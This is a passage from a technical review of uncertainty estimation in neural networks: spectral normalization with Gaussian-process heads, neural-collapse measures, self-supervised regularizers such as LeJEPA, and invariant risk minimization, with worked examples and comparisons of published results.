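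Spectral normalization limits $\alpha$. A typical correction is $g(x) = \sigma(Wx + b)$, where $\sigma$ never increases distances. $W$ can stretch a vector by at most a factor equal to the largest singular value of $W$, called the spectral norm. After each training step, the method estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit $c$, multiplies $W$ by $c$ divided by the norm. For example, a matrix that doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another has a spectral norm of 2. With $c = 0.9$, the method multiplies every entry by 0.45, so the matrix now scales lengths in those directions by 0.9 and 0.225.

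The image networks in the experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions, so the case for the method depends on experimental results. Convolutional layers needed a higher limit to stay accurate, and Liu and colleagues used $c = 6$, but they warned that a large $c$ can lose the bi-Lipschitz property. SNGP also does not constrain batch normalization, which rescales features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that these layers could stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12. In addition, no continuous map from 3,072 input numbers to 640 features can keep every possible image distinct, so a lower bound can hold at best on a smaller set of realistic images.

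### The Gaussian-process head

Preserving distances helps only if the uncertainty score depends on them. With a linear head, confidence depends on how far the features lie from the decision boundary, so an input far from all training data can receive very high confidence. SNGP replaces this head with a Gaussian process, which treats the logit as a random function of the features. Before training, the logits at $z$ and $z'$ have correlation $\exp(-\|z - z'\|^2/2)$. A training example therefore reduces the uncertainty at nearby points and has almost no effect far away, where the variance stays close to its starting value of 1.

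The cost of an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of training examples. SNGP approximates it by passing the features through a fixed random layer with $D = 1{,}024$ outputs:

$$\Phi(z) = \sqrt{2/D}\, \cos(Az + b)$$

The entries of $A$ come from a standard normal distribution, and those of $b$ are uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. The inner product of two such vectors approximates the correlation above, so a linear layer on top of $\Phi$ approximates the Gaussian process. For class $k$, the variance of the logit is

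$$\mathrm{var}_k(x) = \Phi^\top \Sigma_k \Phi, \qquad \Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat p_{ik}(1 - \hat p_{ik})\, \Phi_i \Phi_i^\top$$

where $\hat p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for training example $i$. Suppose 100 training examples have identical features and the model gives class $k$ a probability of 0.5 on each. Since $\Phi$ has a length of about 1, the variance at that point is $1/(1 + 100 \times 0.25) \approx 0.04$. Where $\Phi$ is perpendicular to theirs, it is still 1. SNGP then draws ten sets of logits with the right mean and variance and averages their softmax outputs, so a large variance makes the prediction less confident.

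Liu and colleagues justify this with a worst-case argument, assuming that labels outside the training domain could follow any distribution. The best prediction for $K$ classes is then an average of the learned prediction and equal probabilities of $1/K$, weighted by the probabilities that the input lies inside and outside the domain, respectively. The assumption suits house numbers shown to an animal classifier but is too cautious for hazy farmland, which a classifier may well recognise.

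### Three related methods

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) preceded SNGP, and two more methods followed in 2021. Van Amersfoort and colleagues developed DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), and Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues proposed DDU in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. Each of the four methods needs only one network.

| Method | Constraint | Head | Score for unfamiliar inputs |
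|---|---|---|---|
| DUQ | Penalty on the gradient with respect to the input | One centre per class | Distance to the nearest centre |
| SNGP | Spectral normalization | Gaussian process with random features | Low logits after allowing for their variance |
| DUE | Spectral normalization, including batch normalization | Gaussian process with learned reference points | Entropy of the prediction |
| DDU | Spectral normalization | Ordinary softmax | Density of the features |

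DUQ adds the penalty $\lambda\,(\|\nabla_x g(x)\| - 1)^2$ to the loss, where $g$ is the model, to keep the output's rate of change with respect to the input near 1. The penalty works with any architecture, but Liu and colleagues argue that it suits residual networks poorly. The identity part of a residual block already has a gradient of 1, so the penalty can push the learned correction towards zero.

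DUE addresses a weakness of SNGP's random features. A finite number of these features forms an ordinary linear model, whose uncertainty shrinks everywhere as data accumulate. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this in a one-dimensional regression with a gap in the training data. SNGP's uncertainty inside the gap was high with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as low there as elsewhere. Instead of random features, DUE uses a small set of learned reference points, called inducing points, to summarise the data. Its uncertainty inside the gap remained high.

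A Gaussian-process head does not prevent collapse by itself, and training it together with the features can encourage collapse. Once the model fits the data, the remaining term in the training objective improves as the determinant of the matrix of correlations between inputs shrinks. For two inputs with correlation $r$, the determinant is $1 - r^2$, which falls from 0.75 at $r = 0.5$ to 0.19 at $r = 0.9$. Moving features closer together therefore improves this term, which is why DUE also constrains the network.

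DDU keeps the softmax head unchanged. After training, it fits one Gaussian per class to the features and uses the density of an input's features to measure how unfamiliar the input is. The softmax entropy separately measures ambiguity. A digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is ambiguous but familiar, because a digit classifier's training data contains many like it. DUQ does not separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, because an ambiguous digit can lie between two class centres and far from both.

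### Results from the methods' developers

Liu and colleagues trained a 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, with ten random seeds per method. They measured accuracy and calibration on distorted test images. For OOD detection, they mixed the test set with images of house numbers or images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. The detection score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 100 means perfect separation.

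| Method | Accuracy, distorted images | Calibration error, distorted images | Detection, house numbers | Detection, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 72.9% | 0.153 | 78.1 | 83.5 |
| Spectral normalization only | 72.5% | 0.178 | 97.4 | 85.9 |
| Gaussian process only | 71.7% | 0.175 | 97.6 | 88.7 |
| SNGP | 74.6% | 0.090 | 99.0 | 90.5 |
| DUQ | 71.6% | 0.183 | 97.3 | 85.4 |
| Ensemble of ten | 77.9% | 0.087 | 96.4 | 88.8 |

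SNGP matched the ensemble's calibration and had better detection scores, while taking about a sixth of the time to make predictions. Its accuracy on distorted images was only 1.7 percentage points above the plain network's, compared with a 5-point gain for the ensemble, so the constraint mainly improved the uncertainty estimates. SNGP needs both of its parts, since either one alone made calibration under distortion worse. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, SNGP reduced the calibration error on distorted images from 0.239 to 0.117, below the ensemble's 0.138.

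Mukhoti and colleagues used the same architecture, and in their experiments SNGP's advantage was much smaller. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against images of house numbers, the detection AUROC was 94.4% for a plain softmax network, 94.0% for SNGP, 97.9% for DDU and 97.7% for an ensemble of five. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against a reduced version of ImageNet, it was 81.5% for the plain network and 78.9% for SNGP. SNGP competes with their own method, DDU, but their plain network is also a stronger baseline than Liu's. The two papers use different metrics, so it is hard to tell how much stronger.

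The difference was larger in another DUE comparison, where a Gaussian process on unconstrained features did no better than guessing at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers (49.8% AUROC), but reached 95.9% with the constraint. However, the unconstrained features came from VGG-19, an older architecture without residual connections, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of spectral normalization.

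### A comparison under shift

A network can classify an unfamiliar image correctly. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, therefore tested whether the uncertainty scores identify errors under shift. They call this calibration, but they measure the probability that a wrong prediction receives a higher uncertainty than a correct one, which assesses the ranking that selective prediction requires.

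They distorted images from both CIFAR datasets and from Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. They also trained networks on midday scenes from a driving simulator and tested them on scenes with a progressively lower sun and heavier rain.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Street scenes | Driving simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 78.2 | 76.2 | 81.5 | 85.4 |
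| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.6 | 81.8 | 84.6 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble | 85.0 | 82.4 | 83.5 | 86.3 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 |
| DUQ | 77.3 | training failed | training failed | training failed |
| DDU | 67.3 | 63.5 | 73.1 | 46.7 |

Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only single-pass method to beat plain softmax consistently, although in their simulator results it scored slightly lower, at 85.3 against 85.4. DDU did much worse, and in the simulator its score was less informative than guessing. They attribute this to features containing a lot of information unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. For example, a dark street may look unusual but still be easy to label.

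DDU's density score was designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, not to rank errors, and ranking errors by density alone ignores the softmax entropy that DDU also provides. Adding softmax entropy would not necessarily solve the problem under shift, because Mukhoti and colleagues show that it can be low on unfamiliar inputs. The implementation may also have put DDU at a disadvantage. Postels and colleagues measured an AUROC of 66.3% for DDU's detection of house numbers, compared with 97.9% in Mukhoti's experiments with a different network.

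The CIFAR-10 comparison does not test DUQ's constraint, because Postels and colleagues chose the strength of each constraint by its loss on validation data, and the best strength for DUQ's gradient penalty was zero. They varied the strength in a separate experiment with rotated handwritten digits. Stronger gradient penalties went with worse uncertainty estimates (a correlation of $-0.83$), and stronger spectral normalization showed no clear benefit. If preserving distances were the main reason these methods work, one would expect stronger constraints to improve the uncertainty estimates.

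### What prevents collapse

The architecture may matter more than the normalization. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduce collapse, but that most of the effect comes from residual connections, which carry each block's input forward unchanged. That would explain why the unconstrained VGG network did so badly in the DUE experiment.

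Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, found further evidence for this. They trained networks on handwritten digits, including ambiguous ones, and used the density of the features to detect pictures of clothing. A residual network reached an AUROC of 99% with or without spectral normalization. VGG-16, which has no residual connections, reached 93%. This rose to 100% when they used features from an earlier layer of the same trained network, before the images of each class had become nearly indistinguishable. Distinguishing clothing from digits is easy, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit from adding spectral normalization to the residual network. Still, the VGG result indicates that a trained network can retain the information needed for detection in its middle layers even when the last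 layer has lost it.

Other results support tighter control of the constants. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) describes an architecture that lets the user set both Lipschitz constants directly. It raised DUQ's score for telling pictures of clothing from handwritten digits from 0.862 to 0.896, and from printed letters from 0.900 to 0.964. These are small datasets, on which strict constraints reduce accuracy only slightly.

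*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that small Lipschitz constants increase collapse, because a function with a small constant concentrates its outputs around their mean. This is true of absolute distances, but multiplying all features by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing the relative distances between inputs, and a Gaussian density fitted afterwards adapts to the new scale. A small upper constant is therefore harmful only if the score uses a fixed scale or the constraint shrinks some differences more than others.

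### Which distance to preserve

Spectral normalization controls Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two inputs. For images, this distance often has little to do with meaning. In a greyscale X-ray of 32 by 32 pixels with values between 0 and 1, brightening every pixel by 0.2 moves the image a distance of $\sqrt{1{,}024 \times 0.2^2} = 6.4$. A small shadow that changes 16 pixels by 0.5 moves it only $\sqrt{16 \times 0.5^2} = 2$. If the features preserved these distances, a harmless change of exposure would look more than three times as unusual as a sign of disease. Shifting an image with fine stripes sideways by one pixel can also produce a large distance.

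Postels and colleagues suggest this is why stronger constraints did not help. The methods' developers also recognise the problem. Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a deep network because distances between raw images are less meaningful. Liu and colleagues require distances between features to reflect a meaningful distance between inputs, such as similarity of content, and argue that the two bounds together ensure this. However, the bounds from spectral normalization apply to Euclidean distance, and the proof does not show that they hold for a distance based on content.

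The choice of distance also limits how much the constraint can improve the predictions. In the pneumonia example, preserving distances keeps the X-ray machine's effect on the image in the features. This helps to detect images from a hospital with an unfamiliar machine. Preserving distances would also help under heavy cloud, where Lehmann and colleagues found that steady features accompanied overconfidence. But the head can still use the machine's effect on the image to predict disease, and the uncertainty score would not rise if a familiar machine began to serve healthier patients.

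Text may suit these methods better, because a language model first turns words into vectors whose distances partly reflect meaning. Liu and colleagues applied SNGP to BERT, a pretrained transformer, to sort chatbot requests into 150 services. A limit $c$ just below 1 was enough for the transformer's dense layers, much closer to the theorem's condition than the image network's limit of 6. On a test set that included requests belonging to none of the 150 services, SNGP raised the AUROC for detecting those requests from 89.7% to 96.9%. It lowered the calibration error from 0.024 to 0.014, about the same as an ensemble of ten.

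BERT is small by current standards, and not all newer work on transformers builds on distance preservation. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, instead model the output of each attention block as a Gaussian distribution and carry the uncertainty from one block to the next. They report better calibration with no loss of accuracy in transformers of five and seven layers. Their baselines include an unconstrained Gaussian process on deep features but no distance-preserving network, so the results do not show whether SNGP's gains on BERT extend to later transformers.

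## Keeping features from collapsing

Researchers use the word "collapse" both for the loss of distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs and for features that vary too little across the training data. A network that discards most of the differences between its training inputs can still do well on its training task, but a later task, or the same task after a shift, may depend on those differences. Several methods therefore constrain training to keep the features spread out.

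### Neural collapse and effective rank

Neural collapse is a pattern that Papyan and colleagues described in 2020 for classifiers trained until they fit their data almost perfectly. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean. The means of the $K$ classes end up equally far from their common centre and as far from each other as possible, an arrangement known as a simplex. Measured from that centre, the cosine between any two means is $-1/(K-1)$, so with three classes the means point 120 degrees apart. The weights of the head line up with the class means, and the network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean. The main measure, NC1, is the spread of features within classes relative to the spread between class means, so a low value indicates strong collapse.

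Effective rank, which Roy and Vetterli defined in 2007, measures how many directions the features use. Let $\lambda_j$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the features, which are the variances along its main directions, and let $p_j$ be their shares of the total:

$$p_j = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

With shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the exponent is $0.030 + 3 \times 0.046 \approx 0.168$ and the effective rank is about 1.2. Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4.

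The two measures can conflict. A classifier with complete neural collapse and 100 equally common classes has an effective rank of 99, yet its features encode only the class. Effective rank also depends only on the shares, so features that are constant apart from rounding errors can score highly. Finally, a covariance matrix does not capture what all the feature vectors have in common. The four feature vectors $(10, \pm 1, \pm 1)$ have an effective rank of 2, but the mean cosine between them is 0.97 because the first component is much larger than the others. Studies of collapse therefore often report the mean cosine as well.

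### Detection against transfer

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, measured neural collapse at different layers of a VGG17 network trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. For each layer, they also measured how well its features could be used to detect unfamiliar inputs and how well a linear probe could learn new classes from them. Stronger collapse correlated with better detection ($R = 0.77$) and worse learning of new classes ($R = -0.60$).

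Both correlations have a plausible explanation. If each class occupies a tiny region, most of the feature space is empty, so an unfamiliar input is more likely to land in a gap. But a probe for new classes relies on differences that did not matter for the old ones. A network trained to tell birds from cars can discard the shape of the beak, which a later probe may need to distinguish bird species.

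However, deeper layers are both more collapsed and more specialised in the training classes, and a correlation across layers cannot separate the two. Jimenez and Katzfuss found the opposite for detection, since their density score worked better on an earlier, less collapsed layer of VGG-16. Harun and colleagues instead used the energy score, which is high when at least one logit is large. The best layer for detection may therefore depend on the score or the data.

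Since one set of features seemed unable to serve both purposes, Harun and colleagues gave the network two. An encoder produces features for later tasks, and a projector behind it produces features for classification and detection. The encoder receives an entropy penalty, which keeps each input away from its nearest neighbour in the batch of $N$ inputs:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln \min_{i \neq n} \|\bar z_n - \bar z_i\|$$

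Here $\bar z$ is the feature vector scaled to length 1. Halving the distance between an input and its nearest neighbour adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to that input's term, which grows without limit as the distance goes to zero. The name comes from differential entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is and can be estimated from nearest-neighbour distances. Differential entropy falls to minus infinity when every class shrinks to a point.

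The projector does the reverse. It has two layers whose weights form a simplex from the start and never change during training:

$$\sqrt{\frac{D}{D-1}} \Big(I - \frac{1}{D} \mathbf 1 \mathbf 1^\top\Big)$$

where $D$ is the width of the layer. Because a collapsed classifier arrives at a simplex anyway, fixing the weights in this form should cost little accuracy while encouraging collapse. The researchers also scaled the projector's output to a fixed length. In the encoder, they replaced batch normalization, which relies on statistics of the training data, with group normalization, which treats each input separately.

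The next table gives the main results, averaged over eight unfamiliar datasets such as flowers, aircraft and pets. Transfer error is a probe's error on the new classes. Detection error is the share of unfamiliar images that the system accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

| Network | Error on training classes | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
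| VGG17, plain | 12.2% | 49.5% | 94.9% |
| VGG17, with both constraints | 12.6% | 41.9% | 65.1% |
| ResNet18, plain | 15.4% | 49.4% | 97.4% |
| ResNet18, with both constraints | 16.1% | 47.7% | 69.7% |
| ViT-T (small transformer), plain | 31.8% | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| ViT-T, with both constraints | 32.0% | 52.6% | 83.2% |

The encoder specialises in transfer and the projector in detection. In VGG17, the projector's features had a transfer error of 66.4%, and the encoder's had a detection error of 87.6%, so each did much worse at the other's task.

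The baselines, however, are weak. They are plain networks without any control of collapse. A score unrelated to familiarity would have a detection error of 95%, so the plain VGG17 did no better than guessing, and the plain ResNet18 did slightly worse. Harun and colleagues did not compare their method with earlier ones that address both problems, because those define generalization differently. Even with the constraints, VGG17 accepted about two thirds of the unfamiliar images.

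Further experiments suggest that collapse is only part of the explanation. When the method kept batch normalization but was otherwise unchanged, VGG17's transfer error was 52.0%, worse than the plain network's 49.5%, so the improvement in transfer depended on changing the normalization. For detection, a projector with one fixed layer produced slightly stronger collapse than the standard two (an NC1 of 0.375 against 0.393), but its detection error was higher, at 87.4%. Freezing the weights did help, since a trainable projector also had a higher detection error than the standard fixed one, at 74.0%.

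Harun and colleagues measure what they call "OOD generalization" by training a probe on labelled examples from new datasets with different classes. Low transfer error means that the features contain information that a new head can use. The experiment does not test whether an existing head keeps working on the same labels under shift, which is what a hospital needs when it replaces its scanner.

### A Gaussian target for features learned without labels

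Collapse is a more urgent problem in self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data. A common approach alters each image in several ways, by cropping it, for example, and trains the network to give the altered views similar features. A network can do this perfectly by giving every image the same features. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) proves that adding a second common task, predicting the features of hidden parts of an image, does not rule out this collapse. Earlier methods avoided it with heuristics, such as taking the training targets from a slowly updated copy of the network.

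Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replace the heuristics with an explicit constraint. They require the features to follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has mean zero, a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. For $n$ images with $V$ views each and $d$ features, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{nVd} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{v=1}^{V} \|u_j^v - m_j\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\, \Omega_{\text{SIGReg}}$$

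where $u_j^v$ is the feature vector of view $v$ of image $j$ and $m_j$ is the mean over that image's views. The first term, the alignment term, pulls the views together. The second is called sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization (SIGReg).

Comparing distributions in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg compares them in one dimension at a time. It draws random unit vectors $a$, called slices, and projects all features onto each. For each slice, it computes the characteristic function of the projections, which determines their distribution, and compares it with that of a standard Gaussian. Up to constant factors, the penalty for one view is the average over slices of

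$$\int w(t)\, \Big| \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\mathrm i t\, a^\top u_j} - e^{-t^2/2} \Big|^2 dt$$

where $w(t)$ is a weight that keeps the integral finite. If every feature vector is zero, the first part equals 1 for all $t$, while the Gaussian value at $t = 1$ is 0.61, so complete collapse incurs a penalty. A theorem by Cramér and Wold guarantees that a distribution with standard Gaussian projections in every direction is itself an isotropic Gaussian.

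The argument for this target is that nobody knows in advance which task the features will serve. If a later task depends on a single direction with variance $s$, a ridge regression probe with a penalty of 0.1 recovers a share $s/(s + 0.1)$ of the correct weight. When four directions each have a variance of 1, the probe recovers 91% in each. If the same total variance is split so that one direction has 3.88 and the others have 0.04 each, it recovers 97% in the first but only 29% in the others. Equal variances therefore protect against the worst case, where the task depends on a low-variance direction. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that natural tasks are not the worst case, and that features with unequal variances may suit them better.

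Balestriero and LeCun present LeJEPA as a method with one trade-off parameter that works across datasets and architectures without tuning. Das and Chaudhari found that it learns useful features. In their comparison, a linear probe on a large LeJEPA transformer trained for 100 epochs reached 75.6% on ImageNet. DINO, an older method that relies on heuristics, reached 78.2% with a smaller network, but after 400 epochs. The claim that LeJEPA needs no tuning is less certain, because Das and Chaudhari report that the accuracy of the original LeJEPA networks on ImageNet-100 varied by up to 7.7 points with the trade-off weight $\lambda$.

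Features can also have the right distribution without being meaningful, since a network could assign images to points at random and still produce a perfect Gaussian. Giakoumoglou and colleagues distinguish three failures: a constant encoder, a low effective rank, and features that predict poorly despite an adequate rank. In their experiments with a small transformer, removing the alignment between views lowered probe accuracy by 13.4 points. A contrastive method, which pushes different images apart, reached 51.6% without an explicit regularizer and 55.0% with one. At this scale, preventing collapse mattered less than what the network learned to predict.

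### What the Gaussian penalty misses

Das and Chaudhari tested whether SIGReg can detect collapsed features. They constructed batches of 256 feature vectors in 64 dimensions, confined them to a random subspace and adjusted them to minimise the SIGReg penalty. Used as a statistical test at the 5% level, SIGReg accepted all batches that spanned only 48 dimensions and 90% of those that spanned 32.

The reason is sampling noise. When features with the right total variance fill only $r$ of $d$ dimensions, the variance differs from slice to slice, and the size of these differences is

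$$\frac{2(d - r)}{r(d + 2)}$$

For $r = 48$ and $d = 64$, this is 0.010. Even perfectly Gaussian features vary randomly by about $2/n$, which is 0.008 for a batch of 256, so the collapse is hard to distinguish from noise. Using more slices changes neither number. A batch of 1,024 lowers the noise to 0.002, and SIGReg then rejects the batches with 48 dimensions. The artificial batches are a hard test, but the weakness also appears in training, where the effective dimension of LeJEPA features stayed well below $d$ throughout.

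Their second objection is that the two terms of the objective conflict. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of a feature vector is independent of its direction, but the alignment term favours short vectors for ambiguous images. If the views of image $j$ all have length $\rho_j$ and their directions disagree by $D_j$, the term is proportional to $\sum_j \rho_j^2 D_j$. Suppose a clear image has $D = 0.1$, an ambiguous one has $D = 0.4$, and one must have vectors of length 1 and the other vectors of length 2. The sum is $4 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 0.4 = 0.8$ if the clear image gets the longer vectors, and 1.7 if the ambiguous one does.

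Das and Chaudhari therefore constrain lengths and directions separately, let them depend on each other, and prove that this still prevents collapse. On ImageNet-100, SIGReg reached a probe accuracy of 78.9%. A version that constrained lengths and directions and required them to be independent reached 80.0%, and dropping the independence requirement raised this to 81.0%. Their final method, PolarReg, reached 82.4%. These gains were measured on the dataset used for training. On images less like the training data, such as galaxies, chest X-rays and CT scans, PolarReg performed about as well as most other self-supervised methods.

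### Collapse before the constrained layer

Many networks apply the constraint to the output of a projector but use the encoder before it for the task. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SADL*, found that the encoder's features can then collapse much more than the projector's output. They studied two world models, LeWM and INTACT, which predict the consequences of actions and use the predictions for control. The projectors contain batch normalization, which subtracts the mean of the batch. Adding the same vector to all encoder features therefore does not change the output, so the constraint provides no gradient against a large shared component. After one epoch of training with a regularizer, differences between inputs accounted for only 3–5% of the squared length of the encoder features, compared with 30–42% at the projector.

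In one INTACT run on four control tasks, which used VISReg (a relative of SIGReg) as its constraint, the success rate fell from 55.67% after the first epoch to 24.75% after the fifth. Over the same period, the effective rank of the encoder features fell from 13.74 to 6.64, and the mean cosine between them rose from 0.910 to 0.997. An untrained INTACT model succeeds about 20% of the time, so the model lost most of its gain from training. The tasks were the same in training and testing, so the decline and the collapse occurred together without any distribution shift.

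SIGReg did not reliably prevent collapse either. Sun and colleagues trained LeWM with ten random seeds and counted a run as collapsed if differences between inputs made up less than 5% of the representations' squared length. All ten runs collapsed without a regularizer, and five collapsed with SIGReg. No SIGReg run collapsed with an attention implementation that differs only in numerical details, although the share stayed below 50% in all ten.

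These measures are only loosely related to performance, however. One INTACT run with SIGReg reached 92% success when differences between inputs made up only 5% of the squared length. With another spreading penalty, 5 of 24 runs had well-spread features, but their success rates fell below 30%. Effective rank was misleading in the ten LeWM runs without a regularizer. Its median was 69, higher than in healthy networks, because the remaining variation was numerical noise.

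SADL adds a penalty on the encoder whenever its features vary less than the projector's output requires. None of the ten LeWM runs with this penalty collapsed. Success after one epoch rose from 32% to 65%, and the effective rank of the encoder features rose from about 15 to 53. Once the encoder features no longer collapsed, the Gaussian target was not essential. INTACT succeeded 95.6% of the time with SIGReg's Gaussian target and 95.4% with a constraint that places the features on a sphere.

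A penalty can also fail because its gradient does not reach the weights that have to change. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, caused collapse in small language models by weakening their residual connections. They then added penalties on low rank, including one whose gradient was about a tenth as large as the task's, but none repaired the collapse. The weights that determine which tokens the model attends to received almost no gradient, because changing the attention pattern has no effect when all tokens are represented alike. Restoring the weakened connections let the rank recover in all 18 networks, but their loss stayed 0.21–0.56 nats above that of a healthy network, so rank alone is a poor sign that a model works again.

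### Tests under shift

Preventing collapse, like preserving distances, keeps information in the features but does not determine which information a head uses. A head can still rely on how the X-ray machine makes its images look.

The most direct evidence about shift comes from *Collapse-Aware Regularization for Reliable Reasoning Under Distribution Shift*, in which Vo and Nguyen (2026) studied the hidden states of three transformers on four reasoning benchmarks. The test problems were harder than the training problems, required more steps, or followed different templates or rules. A network's loss on familiar validation data is often a poor predictor of which checkpoint (saved version) will do best on such problems. Vo and Nguyen therefore use only familiar data to compute a Collapse Risk Criterion from the effective rank of each layer's features and the average cosine similarity between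 them.

This criterion correlated more strongly with errors under shift than validation loss or standard confidence scores did. Choosing checkpoints by it improved performance on the shifted problems with little loss on familiar ones. The correlation could arise simply because collapse and poor generalization both develop late in training. Vo and Nguyen provide stronger evidence by also using the criterion as a penalty during training, and average performance under shift improved for every combination of benchmark and transformer. They describe the criterion as a practical substitute for shifted validation data, without a formal guarantee. Because it applies to a whole network, a user would still need an uncertainty score to decide which individual answers to withhold.

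Das and Chaudhari obtain such a score from the length of the feature vector. Because ambiguous images receive short vectors, they expected images unlike the training data to receive short vectors too. With a PolarReg network trained on ImageNet, the score separated ImageNet images from galaxies, chest X-rays and retinal scans with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.95. It did not detect mild blur or changes of contrast, to which training had made the features insensitive. On ImageNet itself, keeping only the 10% of images with the longest vectors raised the probe's accuracy from 76.7% to 91.8%. Detection and useful features can therefore coexist in one representation to some degree, despite the conflict Harun and colleagues found, although the two studies used different networks and tests.

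Das and Chaudhari also ran a small test that kept the task the same and changed the data. They trained one PolarReg network on colour images and another on depth images, using only daytime scenes from a simulator, and fitted a linear classifier to each network's features to recognise 18 locations. At night, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 30.3% with colour images but only from 79.3% to 71.6% with depth images. Both networks had the same constraint, so the constraint alone did not keep the colour features usable at night. Depth images helped because they change less at night. Das and Chaudhari then used 8,192 unlabelled daytime pairs of colour and depth images to rotate the depth features to match the colour features. With the rotated depth features, the existing colour classifier reached 68.5% accuracy at night.

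## Requiring one classifier to work in every environment

A constraint can also influence which features the head relies on, if training keeps the environments separate instead of pooling them. For example, two hospitals might use portable X-ray machines mostly for their sickest patients, with one hospital doing so more strictly than the other. The look of a portable image would then predict pneumonia in both hospitals, but more strongly in one, whereas a shadow on the lung would predict it equally well in both. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a method (IRM) that uses such differences to discard unstable features. It searches for a representation on which the same head is the best possible one in every environment.

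### From causal prediction to a penalty

IRM grew out of invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen published in 2016. Their method assumes that environments may change anything except how the label's direct causes produce it. It fits a regression on each subset of the input variables in every environment and looks for subsets whose errors have the same distribution in all of them.

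Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables:

$$x_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad y = x_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad x_2 = y + \varepsilon_3$$

Here $x_1$ is a cause of $y$ and $x_2$ is an effect. The noise terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ have variance $\sigma^2$, and $\varepsilon_3$ has variance 1. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best linear predictor from both inputs gives $x_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + 1)$, which is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. ERM therefore relies almost entirely on $x_2$ and fails when something other than $y$ determines it. The best predictor from $x_1$ alone has a weight of 1 in both environments and still works when this happens. Minimising the loss in the worst training environment does not lead to this predictor either, because it is equivalent to ERM with different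 weights on the environments.

Invariant causal prediction would reject even $x_1$ here, because the errors of the correct predictor have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The method is also impractical for images. A single pixel is not a cause of the label in any useful sense, and the number of subsets to test doubles with each added variable, so 20 variables have more than a million.

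IRM learns features instead of selecting variables, and it requires only that the best head stay the same. Let $R_e$ be the average loss in environment $e$. The objective is

$$\min_{f, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ f) \;\text{ for every } e$$

The problem has two levels. The outer problem is to find features $f$ and a head $w$ with a low total loss, and each constraint contains an inner problem, which is to find the best head for one environment. For the usual losses, the constraints mean that inputs with the same features have the same expected label in every environment where those features occur.

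Solving the inner problems at every training step would be expensive, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes the head to the number 1, which makes the network's output $f(x)$ the prediction itself, and penalises any environment in which a slightly larger or smaller multiplier would lower the loss:

$$\min_f \sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w \cdot f) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

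The squared distance between the head and each environment's own best head would be a more obvious penalty, but it is discontinuous at the solution that training should find. As an unstable feature shrinks towards zero, the best head compensates by giving it an ever larger weight.

### Colored MNIST

The standard test for IRM is a modified version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every environment. Each image is also coloured red or green, and colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

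ERM relies on colour because colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in the pooled training data, compared with 75% for shape. When the two conflict, colour is more likely to be right.

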